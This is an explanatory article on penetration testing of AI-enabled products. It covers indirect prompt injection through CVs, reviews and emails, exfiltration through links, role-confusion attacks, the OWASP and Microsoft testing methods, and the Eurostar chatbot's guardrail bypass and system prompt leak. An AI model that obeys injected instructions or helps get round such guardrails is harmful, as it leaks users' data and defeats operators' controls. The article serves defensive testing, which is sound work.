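# Penetration Testing of AI-Enabled Products, from Chatbots to Industrial Copilots

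## Penetration testing and what a language model adds to a product

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system, within an agreed scope and time, to find and demonstrate vulnerabilities. Organisations have long commissioned such tests of their networks and websites. Many products testers now receive also contain a large language model (LLM), a program that extends text by predicting, one fragment or "token" at a time, what is likely to come next. Some are chatbots on company websites, while others read an employee's email, run code or help engineers operate a plant.

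The model brings a weakness of its own, prompt injection: text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. How much damage an injection can do depends on what the product lets the model read and do, so a penetration tester has to examine the whole product. (AI red teaming, a broader practice, may also cover harmful content and failures with ordinary users.)

### A conventional test, from scope to retest

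The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008). A retest often follows. For example, an energy supplier might commission a penetration test of the website where its customers check their accounts.

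Before anyone touches the website, the client and testers agree on a written scope that states which systems the testers may attack, by what means and at what hours. This agreement matters because the attacks are real and may break the system, a risk that experienced testers can reduce but never remove.

Reconnaissance comes next. The testers collect the names and addresses of the supplier's machines, work out which software versions run on them and check those versions against databases of known vulnerabilities. On a website, they also list every place that accepts input. In this case, they find a search box that looks up accounts by customer name.

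The box has an SQL injection flaw. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, gives the textbook example in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*. The website builds its query by joining a fixed piece of SQL, roughly "fetch the balance of the customer named", to whatever the visitor typed. Quotation marks show where the name begins and ends. If a visitor types a quotation mark, the name ends early and the database treats the rest of the entry as more SQL. If the visitor then adds a condition that is true of every customer, the database returns every customer's balance.

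At this point, an automated scanner would report that the site may be vulnerable. Penetration testers then exploit the flaw to confirm that it exists and demonstrate its impact. According to Scarfone and colleagues, most tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that give more access than any single one would. The testers might read a few balances, find an administrator's password in the same database and start reconnaissance again from the administrator's account.

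The report lists each vulnerability with a risk rating and advice on how to fix it. Scarfone and colleagues also ask testers to look for root causes, because a single missing check often points to a weakness in how the organisation writes its software.

After the repair, the testers repeat the attack. For SQL injection, this retest can come close to proving that the flaw is gone, because the standard repair removes its cause. The developer replaces the query that mixed SQL with the visitor's text with a parameterised query. The program first defines the SQL with a placeholder, then passes in the visitor's text as its value. Whatever the visitor types, the database looks for a customer with exactly that name. A few parts of a query, such as table names, cannot be placeholders, so OWASP advises developers to choose those from a fixed list of permitted values.

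The client also decides how much the testers know beforehand. In a white-box test, the client gives them full information about the system, such as design documents and source code. In a black-box test, they start with no inside knowledge, as an outside attacker would. *Penetration testing*, advice from Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, recommends white-box tests to most organisations, although black-box tests sound more realistic. Another Jisc page, *Penetration Testing*, explains that most firms charge by the hour, so the client pays black-box testers to discover things it could have told them.

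The case for white-box testing is stronger when a product contains a language model. *Pentest of AI/LLM Systems* (2026), in which the German testing firm usd AG describes its method, calls a purely black-box approach particularly inefficient because the model's behaviour varies by chance. Presumably this is because an attack may fail due to a sound defence or just bad luck, and a tester who cannot see the design has little evidence to tell which.

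### One request through an LLM product

Suppose a customer asks the assistant on a retailer's website about returning a heater. The retailer's software adds other text to the question, sends it all to the model and acts on the response.

| Step | In the example | What matters for security |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions: answer questions about orders and returns, and be brief | Trusted text, as long as only the developer can edit it |
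| User message | "Can I still return the heater I bought in October?" | Untrusted text enters |
| Retrieved documents | The software fetches matching documents, here the returns policy and some customer reviews of the heater (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG) | Untrusted text enters with the reviews |
| Model output | A structured request to look up the customer's order | Still only text |
| Tool call | The software carries out the look-up and adds the result to the model's input | Output takes effect, and the result may bring in more untrusted text |
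| Display | The browser shows the model's final answer, with a link to the returns form | Output takes effect |

The model's output does nothing until other software acts on it. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) describes two common ways this happens. A program can place the output in a web page, or it can build a command from the output and execute it with no human watching. If the retailer's page inserts the answer without checking it for web code, an attacker who can steer the answer may be able to run code in a customer's browser. Web testers have known about this kind of flaw for years, though the route through the model is new.

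Many products run a model in a loop. In an agent, the model chooses and makes a series of tool calls to complete a task, and the result of each call goes back into its input. Text that enters in one round can therefore influence an action several rounds later.

The testers at usd AG begin by tracing this path with the client. They ask which components accept outside text, where the product stores it and where it enters the model's input. In the retailer's case, the heater reviews deserve close attention because strangers write them, and the customer who asked about returns may never see the review that the model processed.

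### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

In the simplest form of prompt injection, a user contradicts the developer's instructions. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), an ongoing series of posts by the software developer who named the attack in 2022, describes a translation app that consists of one English sentence telling a model to translate whatever follows into French. A user who tells the model to ignore that instruction and write a pirate poem in Spanish gets the poem. This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types the instructions into the product.

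In indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to use the product. They leave instructions in material the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page, an email or a product review. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line of text in their CV that tells the model to approve them for interview, and the recruiter, who is using the tool as usual, may not notice.

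A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or rules forbid, such as instructions for making a weapon. An injection instead targets the application around the model and, often, another person who uses it. People often confuse the two terms, and Willison thinks this leads companies to buy the wrong protection. A filter trained only on jailbreaks may catch a disguised request for a napalm recipe but let through an instruction to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a certain address. That instruction contains nothing forbidden and would be a legitimate request from the mailbox's owner, but it is an attack when it arrives in a stranger's email.

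The categories overlap. Many products keep some of their content rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the system prompt can also be a jailbreak.

### Why the database repair has no equivalent

Willison named prompt injection by analogy with SQL injection, since in both cases a developer joins trusted instructions to untrusted text. NIST draws the same comparison, noting that data and instructions reach the model through one channel. But David C considers the comparison dangerous because the weaknesses look similar, and security staff who know SQL injection will therefore expect a fix like the parameterised query.

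A database engine executes SQL and stores or compares values. Because it handles the two differently, a program can pass them in separately and the engine keeps them separate. A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's question, the reviews and the results of tool calls as a single sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from the whole sequence. Developers tag the system, user and tool text and train models to give some parts more authority than others. But the tags are part of the same sequence, and their influence comes from training rather than from anything in the architecture that enforces it.

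Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how reliably models use the tags to identify the source of text. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activations, whether it represents a piece of text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or its own reasoning. They then tagged an entire short conversation about gardening as user text. On gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the classifiers gave passages that sounded like the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% for reasoning and 2% for user text. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

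Models resist some injections. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where the rate was 26%. When they added text in the style of the model's reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70%. They argue that models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but don't reliably track where text comes from. If they are right, more training on known attacks will help against those attacks but much less against new ones.

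David C prefers another comparison, the "confused deputy", which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own privileges on their behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls an LLM "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that some tricks will work and to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger is allowed to do.

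SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few were protected. A decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare on websites. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from LLM products if their developers do not design for prompt injection from the start.

### Five levels of integration depth

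Integration depth is how much a product lets its model read and do. Five levels cover most of the range:

1. Text only. The model works from the system prompt and the user's message, like the translation app. An attacker can extract embarrassing text or perhaps the system prompt itself. Anything worse depends on a flaw elsewhere, for instance in how the product displays the output.

2. Reading documents. The product adds files or web pages that other people may have written, as the CV-scoring tool does. Indirect injection becomes possible, and an attacker can falsify an answer that somebody relies on.

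3. Reading a user's private data. An assistant that summarises a mailbox is an example. Now there is something to steal, though the attacker still needs a way to move it out (exfiltration). Leaving out a "send" function may not be enough. Willison describes an injection that makes the model encode private data and show the user a false error message, which asks them to paste the code into the attacker's website.

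4. Running tools or code. The model's output triggers commands or changes in other systems. A coding agent with access to a developer's command line belongs here. To estimate the possible harm, David C would ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.

5. Acting on physical equipment. The assistant switches devices or changes the settings of machinery. Ye and colleagues cite earlier research in which an email invitation could let an attacker turn on a boiler. In a plant, the equivalent might be a changed temperature limit or an open valve.

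Real products do not follow these levels in order. One may run code without seeing any private data, and the combination of powers can matter more than the highest of them. Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, limits such combinations. Within one session, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Willison liked the rule but objected that untrustworthy input and the power to change things together can do harm without the third property. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that the "sensitive" property covers any system that matters, private or not. On that reading, a plant assistant that reads outside documents and adjusts machinery has all three properties, and the rule would require human approval or some other reliable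 check on what it does.

### What changes for the tester

A language model makes language itself an attack surface. A prompt injection can take any wording, whereas an SQL injection has to follow the grammar of SQL, which gives a scanner something definite to try. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase them endlessly. The older attack surface also remains, since most LLM products reach their users as websites, apps or programming interfaces. usd AG still expects classic vulnerabilities in them, all the more because development teams work under heavy time pressure.

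The same text injected into a language model's input may work on one attempt and fail on the next, whereas a quotation mark that breaks a database query will normally break it again. usd AG's testers therefore repeat and vary their attacks and record how often they succeed.

The hardest change for testers is that some flaws cannot be completely fixed. Willison reports on an October 2025 experiment in which 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had shown attack success rates near zero in their original tests. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and the 500 participants in a competition with a $20,000 prize fund got past all of them. In the same month, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey,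 called prompt injection an unsolved security problem. A retest therefore proves less for prompt injection than for SQL injection. If the old attack now fails, the client learns only about that wording, and the tester still has to check whether the model keeps the access that made the attack worth trying.

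## Planning a test: the OWASP guide and Microsoft's procedure

No tester can try every wording that might steer a language model, so much of what a test finds depends on the plan. Two free publications help with planning. OWASP's lists things to test, and Microsoft's explains how the company's red team chose what to attack in more than 100 products. A team can use Microsoft's method to decide which harms matter in its product, then check OWASP's list for anything missed.

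### The OWASP AI Testing Guide

OWASP published version 1 of its AI Testing Guide on 26 November 2025. OWASP's better-known Top 10 for LLM applications, since updated (OWASP, 2026), lists risks, whereas the guide explains how to test for them. In *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, an introduction on the blog of the security firm SecureLayer7, Srivastava says the guide fills a gap left by conventional web application tests, which may not reveal whether an attacker can manipulate the model, whether document retrieval leaks confidential data or whether someone has poisoned the training data.

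The guide divides an AI system into four layers:

| Layer | Test cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Direct and indirect prompt injection, leaks of sensitive data, disclosure of the system prompt, unsafe output, limits on what agents do |
| Model | 7 | Inputs crafted to cause wrong classifications, poisoned training sets, reconstruction of training data from the model's output |
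| Infrastructure | 6 | Tampering with the supply chain, exhaustion of computing resources, plugins that overstep their boundaries, theft of the model during development |
| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, exfiltration while the product runs, diversity of the dataset, consent |

That makes 32 tests, which matches the number of test files in the repository for OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*. Some secondary pages give the wrong total. For example, *owasp-ai-testing*, mastepanoski's condensed version for AI agents, gives 44, although the test numbers it lists also add up to 32. OWASP's repository contains no edition later than version 1.

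The guide covers more than a normal penetration test because its stated aim is trustworthiness, not only security. Judging by their titles, about ten of the 32 test cases concern matters other than security, such as bias, false statements and whether the system can explain its answers. A client who orders "the OWASP tests" should therefore agree with the testers on which ones to run. The choice also depends on access, since testers can hardly check training data for poisoning if the client rents its model from a supplier that keeps the data private. For such products, most of the work will probably be in the application and infrastructure layers.

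### One test case from objective to remedy

Each test case has an objective, attack inputs, responses that would indicate a vulnerability, and advice on fixing it. The second application test, for indirect prompt injection, suits the retailer's assistant from the previous section because its software fetches customer reviews of a heater along with the returns policy.

The objective is to find out whether content from outside sources can manipulate the system. For the retailer, the question is whether someone who posts a review can change what the assistant tells other customers.

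For the attack, mastepanoski suggests hiding instructions in documents, web pages, emails and less visible places such as image descriptions. On a test copy of the shop, the retailer's testers could post a review that combines an ordinary opinion of the heater with an instruction to tell customers they cannot return it. A tester would then log in as a different customer and ask about returns.

If the assistant gives the correct answer, the testers still know little, because the software may never have fetched the review. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a separate project called the AI Exchange, therefore advises testers to add the document as an attacker would, confirm that the software retrieves it, and only then test whether the model acts on it. They should also plant instructions in documents that rank low for the question, since search systems sometimes fetch unexpected passages.

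Testers need to decide in advance how they will recognise a successful attack. OWASP gives the example of a support ticket with white text on a white background, which instructs the assistant to find the main database password and include it in the reply. The automated check tests whether the assistant called the tool that retrieves passwords and then called any tool that sends data out. The retailer's case is harder to automate because a model can word a false returns policy in many ways, so a person or a second model has to read the answers.

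When an attack succeeds, OWASP asks testers to weigh the severity of the harm against the likelihood that someone will deliver the attack before deciding whether the product fails the test. Severity depends on context, so a chatbot that quotes a price may be harmless on one website but create a legal dispute for a car dealership. The retailer's result looks bad on both counts, since a false policy could cost customers money and anyone can post a review. Testers should also assume that attackers already know the technique, and should not dismiss a severe outcome because few attempts produced it.

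mastepanoski lists four remedies: keep outside content apart from the system's instructions, clean it before the model reads it, verify where it came from, and give the model as few privileges as possible when outside data triggers an action. Separation and cleaning may make the attack succeed less often, but Ye and colleagues found that models track the source of text unreliably, so the retailer shouldn't depend on either. The retailer would do better to leave reviews out of the model's input when a customer asks about returns, or to have ordinary code display the official policy beside the answer. The testers would then repeat the attack with the old review and several new ones.

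### Starting from the impact

The catalogue leaves open which of its tests deserve the most time. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, describe how Microsoft's AI red team made that choice. They break every attack into the same components, which they call an ontology, and illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's email:

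| Component | Meaning | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The email assistant |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods and the exact steps | Send an email with a hidden instruction to show a malicious link |
| Weakness | The vulnerability that makes the attack possible | The model often fails to distinguish instructions from data |
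| Impact | What happens as a result | The user clicks the link, which steals data or installs malware |

Where possible, the team labels tactics and techniques with entries from ATT&CK and ATLAS, two public catalogues of attack methods run by the US non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK covers computer systems in general and ATLAS covers AI. The actor doesn't have to be hostile. In one operation, the testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond.

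Bullwinkel and colleagues start their planning with impact, which comes last in the table. They first ask what harm could follow in the real world, then work backwards through the ways an adversary could cause it. They base this on what the system can do and where people will use it. The same model might help a novelist in one product and summarise patient records in another, and an attack that matters little in the first could be dangerous in the second.

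Suppose, for example, that the harm is a stranger obtaining private files. The stranger must get text into the model's input, the model must have access to the files, and there must be some way for their contents to reach the stranger. Testers can check each condition separately. If the product has no private files to read, they can skip this attack and test for other harms. A tester who starts with a list of famous jailbreaks may get striking outputs without learning whether anyone could be harmed.

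Testers can also skip attacks that depend on abilities the model lacks. A small model may be unable to read base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, so instructions hidden that way would not work on it. Larger models often can read it. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, it also found that the larger ones generally followed user instructions better, which is useful but may make them easier to jailbreak. Now that models are more capable, testers can probably skip attacks for this reason on fewer products.

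Academic research on attacking AI often uses gradients, which are calculated from a model's internals and show how to alter an input to get a chosen output. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well or better. Gradient attacks take a lot of computation and usually need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide. Hand-written attacks on several parts of a product can be effective. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language rare in training data to learn the names of internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it exfiltrated private user data.

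The figures behind this advice run from 2021 to October 2024, by which time the team had completed more than 80 operations on more than 100 products. The early work focused on application security, and the share that looked for harmful content grew after ChatGPT appeared. The data end a month before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), now a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, so they provide little information about the agents that many companies have deployed since. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer good evidence about how to organise a test but almost none about how secure AI products are, because they do not report how many products had a given flaw or how often attacks succeeded.

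### A conventional flaw behind an AI feature

In one of the five cases they describe, a generative AI system that processed video was exposed to server-side request forgery (SSRF) because it used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common open-source video program. Exploiting this flaw required no trick with language.

In an SSRF attack, the attacker makes someone else's server send a request. A company's server can usually reach internal machines that outsiders can't, so an attacker who chooses where it sends requests can reach them too. Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned the services the product used, then created and uploaded a malicious playlist file. Such a file normally lists the addresses of the pieces of a video, but an attacker can list internal addresses instead for the server to fetch. The testers checked the product's responses for details of internal resources. The flaw could have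 allowed an attacker to reach those resources and gain higher privileges.

The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The update removed the known flaw, and the isolation should limit the damage if somebody finds another one. As with SQL injection, testers can check the repairs with some confidence by uploading the old file again and trying to reach the network from the isolated environment.

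A team that typed prompts into this product for a month might never have found the problem. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite research by Weiss and others on GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot, which found that an eavesdropper could work out the length of each token from the encrypted traffic and use the lengths to reconstruct the chatbot's responses. Training the model better would not have helped, because the leak came from how the products transmitted text.

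### How AI red teaming differs from penetration testing

Microsoft's AI red team found the FFmpeg flaw, but any penetration tester would recognise it as ordinary work. AI red teaming and penetration testing overlap whenever someone attacks a product to show a security consequence, and the email scam above could appear in either kind of report.

AI red teaming and penetration testing differ most clearly when there is no attacker. In another operation, Bullwinkel and colleagues tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without stating their gender, generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the results by hand. This is AI red teaming, but a penetration tester would rarely do it because it involves no break-in. Red teamers may also look for kinds of harm that nobody has defined yet.

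The evidence also differs. Testers can usually reproduce a conventional vulnerability, explain it easily and rate its severity without much argument. With harmful content, Bullwinkel and colleagues often could not tell why a prompt had produced it or how likely the prompt was to do so again, and people may disagree about whether the content is harmful. Prompt injection falls between the two. Everyone can agree that a stranger should not receive a confidential file, but the attack that obtained it may work only one time in ten.

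Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf (2026) argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* that penetration testers should change what they count as success. Their example is an assistant that summarises alerts for a company's security staff and recommends how serious to rate each one. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no human analyst hears about it. The attacker hasn't stolen a password or broken into a server, so a tester who looks only for those things would miss the failure.

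They propose calling it a penetration when an attacker can feasibly make an AI system behave in a way that defeats one of its operational objectives. The tester must state what the attacker can do, show a workable route and observe the behaviour. These conditions keep ordinary mistakes out of the report. For example, it is not a penetration if the assistant misjudges an alert without an attacker's influence, even if the error is serious.

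It is debatable how much of this is new. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that conventional testers already consider business consequences and data integrity, and an experienced tester might well report the downgraded alert under integrity. The proposal seems most useful before the test begins, because it requires the client to write down what the product must never do. Its weakness is that the client may forget something important.

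In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University reviewed AI red teaming and found that its purposes, methods and reporting varied widely. They argued that offering it as an answer to every risk of generative AI verges on "security theater", which is visible effort that reassures people without making them much safer.

Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that some scepticism is healthy. Their approach partly addresses it, because testers attack the whole product as a real adversary would instead of collecting bad answers from a model. The video case, for instance, is hard to dismiss as theatre because it has a specific attacker, route, weakness and consequence, and the product team could verify and repair the weakness.

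A report with no findings may mean that the product is sound or that the testers were unlucky or unskilled. OWASP recommends that testers agree in advance which parts of the system they will cover and how thoroughly, then report every gap in that coverage as a finding. This makes an empty report easier to interpret, though it can't reveal an attack that nobody thought of. Microsoft's own staff tested its products and published five examples, so readers have to trust them about the rest.

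### A plan for an email assistant

Suppose a company plans to give its staff an assistant inside their webmail. It summarises new messages, searches the mailbox to answer questions and reads attachments. It can save a draft reply but cannot send it. Its answers appear as formatted text with links. The company commissions a penetration test before launch.

Microsoft (2025), in an account of its defences against indirect prompt injection, describes possible impacts that range from theft of the user's data to unintended actions with the user's credentials. The plan starts from outcomes like these:

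| Part of the plan | For this assistant |
|---|---|
| Assets | Messages and attachments; password-reset links that arrive by email; the drafts folder; the accuracy of summaries that staff rely on |
| Attackers | A stranger who can send email; an employee with an ordinary account; a criminal who has taken over a supplier's mailbox |
| Entry points | Subject lines, sender names, message text (visible or hidden) and attachments; the user's own questions; the web services behind the assistant |
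| Forbidden outcomes | Mailbox data reaches an outsider; one employee reads another's mail; a summary shows an attacker's link or conceals an important message; a draft appears that the user did not request |
| Test accounts | Two employee accounts and one outside address, with invented mail only |
| Logging | Time, account, full input, model and software versions, filter decisions, tool calls and final display, for every attempt |
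| Stop conditions | Real personal data appears; a test message reaches someone outside the test; the service slows down for other users; the testers find signs of a real intruder |

The supplier is on the list because staff, and perhaps the company's spam filter, already trust its address. The testers put a different made-up code in each mailbox so that they can trace any code that turns up elsewhere. The accounts should use the same model, instructions, tools and permissions that staff will have, as OWASP advises, because a defence that exists only on the test system won't protect them after launch. The log has to include failed attempts, or the testers can't calculate a success rate.

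For each stop condition, the plan should name a person for the testers to call, who decides whether they may continue. An email test can usually stop without harm, but testers in a plant need stricter rules because an interrupted command might leave machinery in a dangerous state.

The first five tests could be:

1. **Summarise ordinary mail.** The testers send harmless messages, including some with legitimate requests such as "please forward these figures to Priya". They check that the summaries are accurate, that filters don't block normal mail and that the logs work. OWASP puts this step before any attack, since otherwise testers can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

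2. **Go around the model.** Logged in as one employee, the testers send requests straight to the search service and ask for the other employee's messages. They also call the draft tool directly with recipients and mailboxes that it should refuse. If the search service returns the wrong person's mail, the product fails, even if the model would have declined to show it. These checks depend on ordinary code, so a single success is usually enough to prove a flaw.

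3. **Deliver a harmless instruction.** From the outside address, the testers send a lunch invitation with an instruction to end the summary with an unusual word. The word does no damage and is easy to search for. They confirm that the message reached the model, then try the instruction in visible text, in hidden text and in an attachment, several times each.

4. **Place a link in the summary.** This is the scam that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe. The outside email tries to make the assistant show a link to the testers' own web page, worded as a notice from the company. Nobody has to click for the test to succeed, because the assistant has already presented a stranger's link as its own. The testers also check whether the page runs any web code that appears in the summary.

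5. **Move the secret code out.** A message from a colleague contains the mailbox's made-up code. An email from outside tries to make the assistant find this code and put it in a link, or in a draft to an outside address. The testers watch the drafts folder and the records of their own web server.

This order saves effort because the first two tests are easy to run and may expose faults that would confuse the later results. The third checks whether instructions in email can influence the model at all, and the last two try to produce outcomes the company has forbidden. Testers can then use automated tools, such as Microsoft's open-source PyRIT, to generate many variants of any attacks that look promising.

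If every injection fails, the testers should still examine what a successful one could do. Bullwinkel and colleagues, like David C, advise designers to plan for a successful injection, and they add that the model may then disclose any private information in its input. The testers can imitate one by typing the attacker's request as the user. This lets them check whether ordinary software stops a draft containing the secret code from going to an unknown address. If the model's refusal is the only obstacle, the company should know that before an attacker finds the right wording.

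### What testers gain from the system prompt, tool definitions and logs

So far, the plan requires little inside knowledge beyond the addresses of the web services. The company could also give the testers the system prompt, the tool definitions and the product's internal logs.

The system prompt would help the testers find rules that exist only as text. If it contained the sentence "Never include links from external senders", they would ask the developers whether any code also removes such links. OWASP warns that a control written only in the system prompt won't withstand injection, so every "never" in the prompt is worth testing. The prompt may also reveal how the developers mark the beginning and end of an email. A tester can imitate those marks to make part of a message look as if it came from the developers.

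Tool definitions list what the model can request and in what form. They sometimes include more than the product appears to offer. The draft tool in this example might accept a field for hidden recipients that the webmail interface doesn't offer. An outsider might find the field after days of guessing, or might never find it. Testers who have the definitions can try it on the first morning, both through the model and by calling the tool directly.

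The logs are most useful when an attack fails, because without them every failure looks the same, with the assistant displaying a normal summary. The logs show whether the email never reached the model, a filter removed the instruction, the model read it without following it, or the model made the forbidden tool call and other software blocked it. If the email never arrived, the testers have to repeat the test. If the model made the call, the injection worked and only the last defence stopped it. Logs also reveal successful attacks that don't show on the screen, such as an unwanted search of the mailbox.

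Logs are especially useful for testing a product with several defences. Microsoft describes combining methods that mark untrusted text with a detector for injections, requests for the user's consent and fixed rules that block known ways of exfiltrating data. A test from outside measures only the combined effect of these defences. With logs, the testers can tell which defence stopped each attack, then ask the company to switch it off in the test system and see whether the next one stops the attack.

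Inside knowledge complicates the risk rating. A stranger who has never seen the developers' exact markings is less likely to imitate them in an attack, so the report should state which findings relied on inside knowledge. It should not rate those findings as negligible, because system prompts leak often enough that OWASP's guide has a separate test for leakage, and an employee who uses the assistant every day has plenty of time to experiment.

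## A public website chatbot: the test of Eurostar's assistant

Eurostar, which runs trains through the Channel Tunnel, has a chatbot on its website that answers customers' general questions. In June 2025 Ross Donald, head of core penetration testing at the British firm Pen Test Partners, reported four flaws in the chatbot to Eurostar, and he published them in December. The chatbot had no access to customer accounts or other Eurostar systems, so the case shows what can go wrong when a chatbot has little integration with other systems.

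Nobody commissioned the test. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* traces it to Donald, a researcher who was planning a train trip from London. Eurostar has a vulnerability disclosure programme, which sets out what outsiders may test and how to report what they find. The programme gave Donald permission to test, but not the source code, logs or test accounts that a paying client could provide.

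### How a message reached the model

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation, so, as Hackaday (2026) explains, the software around it has to send the whole conversation again with each new message. Some products store the conversation on their own servers. Eurostar's server took it from the visitor's browser. Willing (2025), in *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*, describes an exchange that went roughly like this:

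1. The visitor types a question. The browser adds it to the conversation so far and sends everything to Eurostar's server.
2. A guardrail checks the newest message for forbidden content. If the message passes, it gets a cryptographic signature.
3. The server gives the conversation to the model.
4. The browser displays the model's answer and keeps it for the next round.

A signature of this kind is a code that the server calculates from a message using a secret key. If someone changes a word of the message, the code no longer matches, and nobody can calculate a new one without the key. Eurostar could therefore detect edited messages, but its server checked only the latest message's signature.

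| Part of the request | What the server did with it |
|---|---|
| Newest message | Ran the guardrail and checked the signature |
| Earlier messages | Trusted them and passed them to the model |
| Identifiers of the conversation and its messages | Accepted any value |

Suppose a visitor asks when the first train leaves for Paris and gets an answer. The visitor controls the browser, and free tools let anyone pause and edit a request before it reaches the server. The visitor replaces the question about Paris with an instruction that the guardrail would have blocked, then adds a new message that says "thank you" or is blank. The guardrail approves the new message. The model then receives the whole conversation, including the forbidden instruction, as if the guardrail had approved it earlier.

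Checking every signature would stop this edit. But if each signature covers only its own message, an attacker could still delete messages, reorder them or copy in signed ones from another chat. The simplest fix is to store the conversation on the server and accept only the newest message from the browser. A tester can verify this fix with some confidence, because the visitor no longer has a history to edit.

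Eurostar's mistake is common. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined ready-made chatbot plugins for websites and found eight that accepted the conversation history from the browser without verifying it. About 8,000 websites used them. An attacker could invent earlier answers by the assistant and, on seven of the eight, add messages labelled as coming from the system, which the model treats as further instructions from the developer. The plugins' dashboards gave website owners no sign of such an attack.

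### The guardrail bypass

Donald fully demonstrated this finding by altering earlier messages, which the model then acted on. A conventional web test would very likely have found the missing check too, because web testers routinely edit what a browser sends to see whether the server detects the change. But a tester new to language models might have overlooked what an attacker could do with an edited history.

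The bypass's importance is less clear. The developer mldangelo, who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for red teaming language models, argues that most of Donald's report does not describe vulnerabilities. In mldangelo's view, a vulnerability must let someone cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm. A public help chatbot with no tools or private data has little to protect, so a visitor who gets past its guardrail can only make it produce different text.

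mldangelo is right about the harm Donald demonstrated, and Donald himself wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious". But Eurostar had installed the guardrail for a reason, and anyone able to edit a request could get around it. A commissioned report would normally include a control that fails so easily, even with a low rating, because the client may rely on it more heavily later. According to Willing, Donald's main worry was what would happen once the chatbot could reach personal data or account details.

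### Disclosure of the system prompt

Once past the guardrail, Donald used prompt injection to get the system prompt and the name of the underlying model. He did not obtain other customers' data.

Testers should be a little wary of such results, because a model's output sometimes gives the wrong model name and can include a plausible but made-up system prompt. If several fresh conversations produce the same long text, it is probably genuine, and in a white-box test the client can confirm it.

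The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. mldangelo points out that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of Claude's consumer apps and that xAI does the same for Grok, so a leak isn't necessarily a breach, though it would be if the developers had put a password in the prompt. Eurostar's prompt told the model to write its links in HTML, which would give an attacker a good idea of what to try next.

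A leak can also reveal much more than the prompt. Akdag's *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, a poster at the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, describes an attack on another company's support chatbot, within the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. An attacker with only a browser and no login could obtain the full system prompt, details of the infrastructure and the definitions of the chatbot's internal tools.

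A conventional web test would probably have missed Eurostar's leak. Web testers look for exposed files and overly detailed error messages, but here they would have had to extract the information from a model.

### Answers that could run as code

Eurostar's developers had the model write HTML so that the chatbot could link to help articles, and the web page inserted that HTML without cleaning it. HTML can also contain scripts, and the browser doesn't restrict it to the links the developers wanted. Donald got the model to return HTML and script he chose, using only harmless examples.

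Cross-site scripting (XSS) is running an attacker's script inside someone else's website. The script can often read what the page shows and act with the user's privileges. But Donald's script ran only in his own chat window. Testers call this "self-XSS" and usually rate its severity as low, because an attacker would have to talk victims into attacking themselves. As mldangelo notes, the bug bounty company HackerOne does not accept reports of self-XSS unless it affects other accounts. Donald warned that a real attacker could place a malicious script or a fraudulent link inside what looked like a genuine Eurostar answer, but he did not show a way to deliver one to another customer.

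Web testers routinely check for XSS, so a conventional test should have found this flaw. A tester normally types a scrap of HTML into a box and checks whether the page displays it as text or treats it as code. But with a chatbot, the tester must also get the model to repeat the HTML, which may take several attempts. An automated scanner that tries only once could easily miss the flaw.

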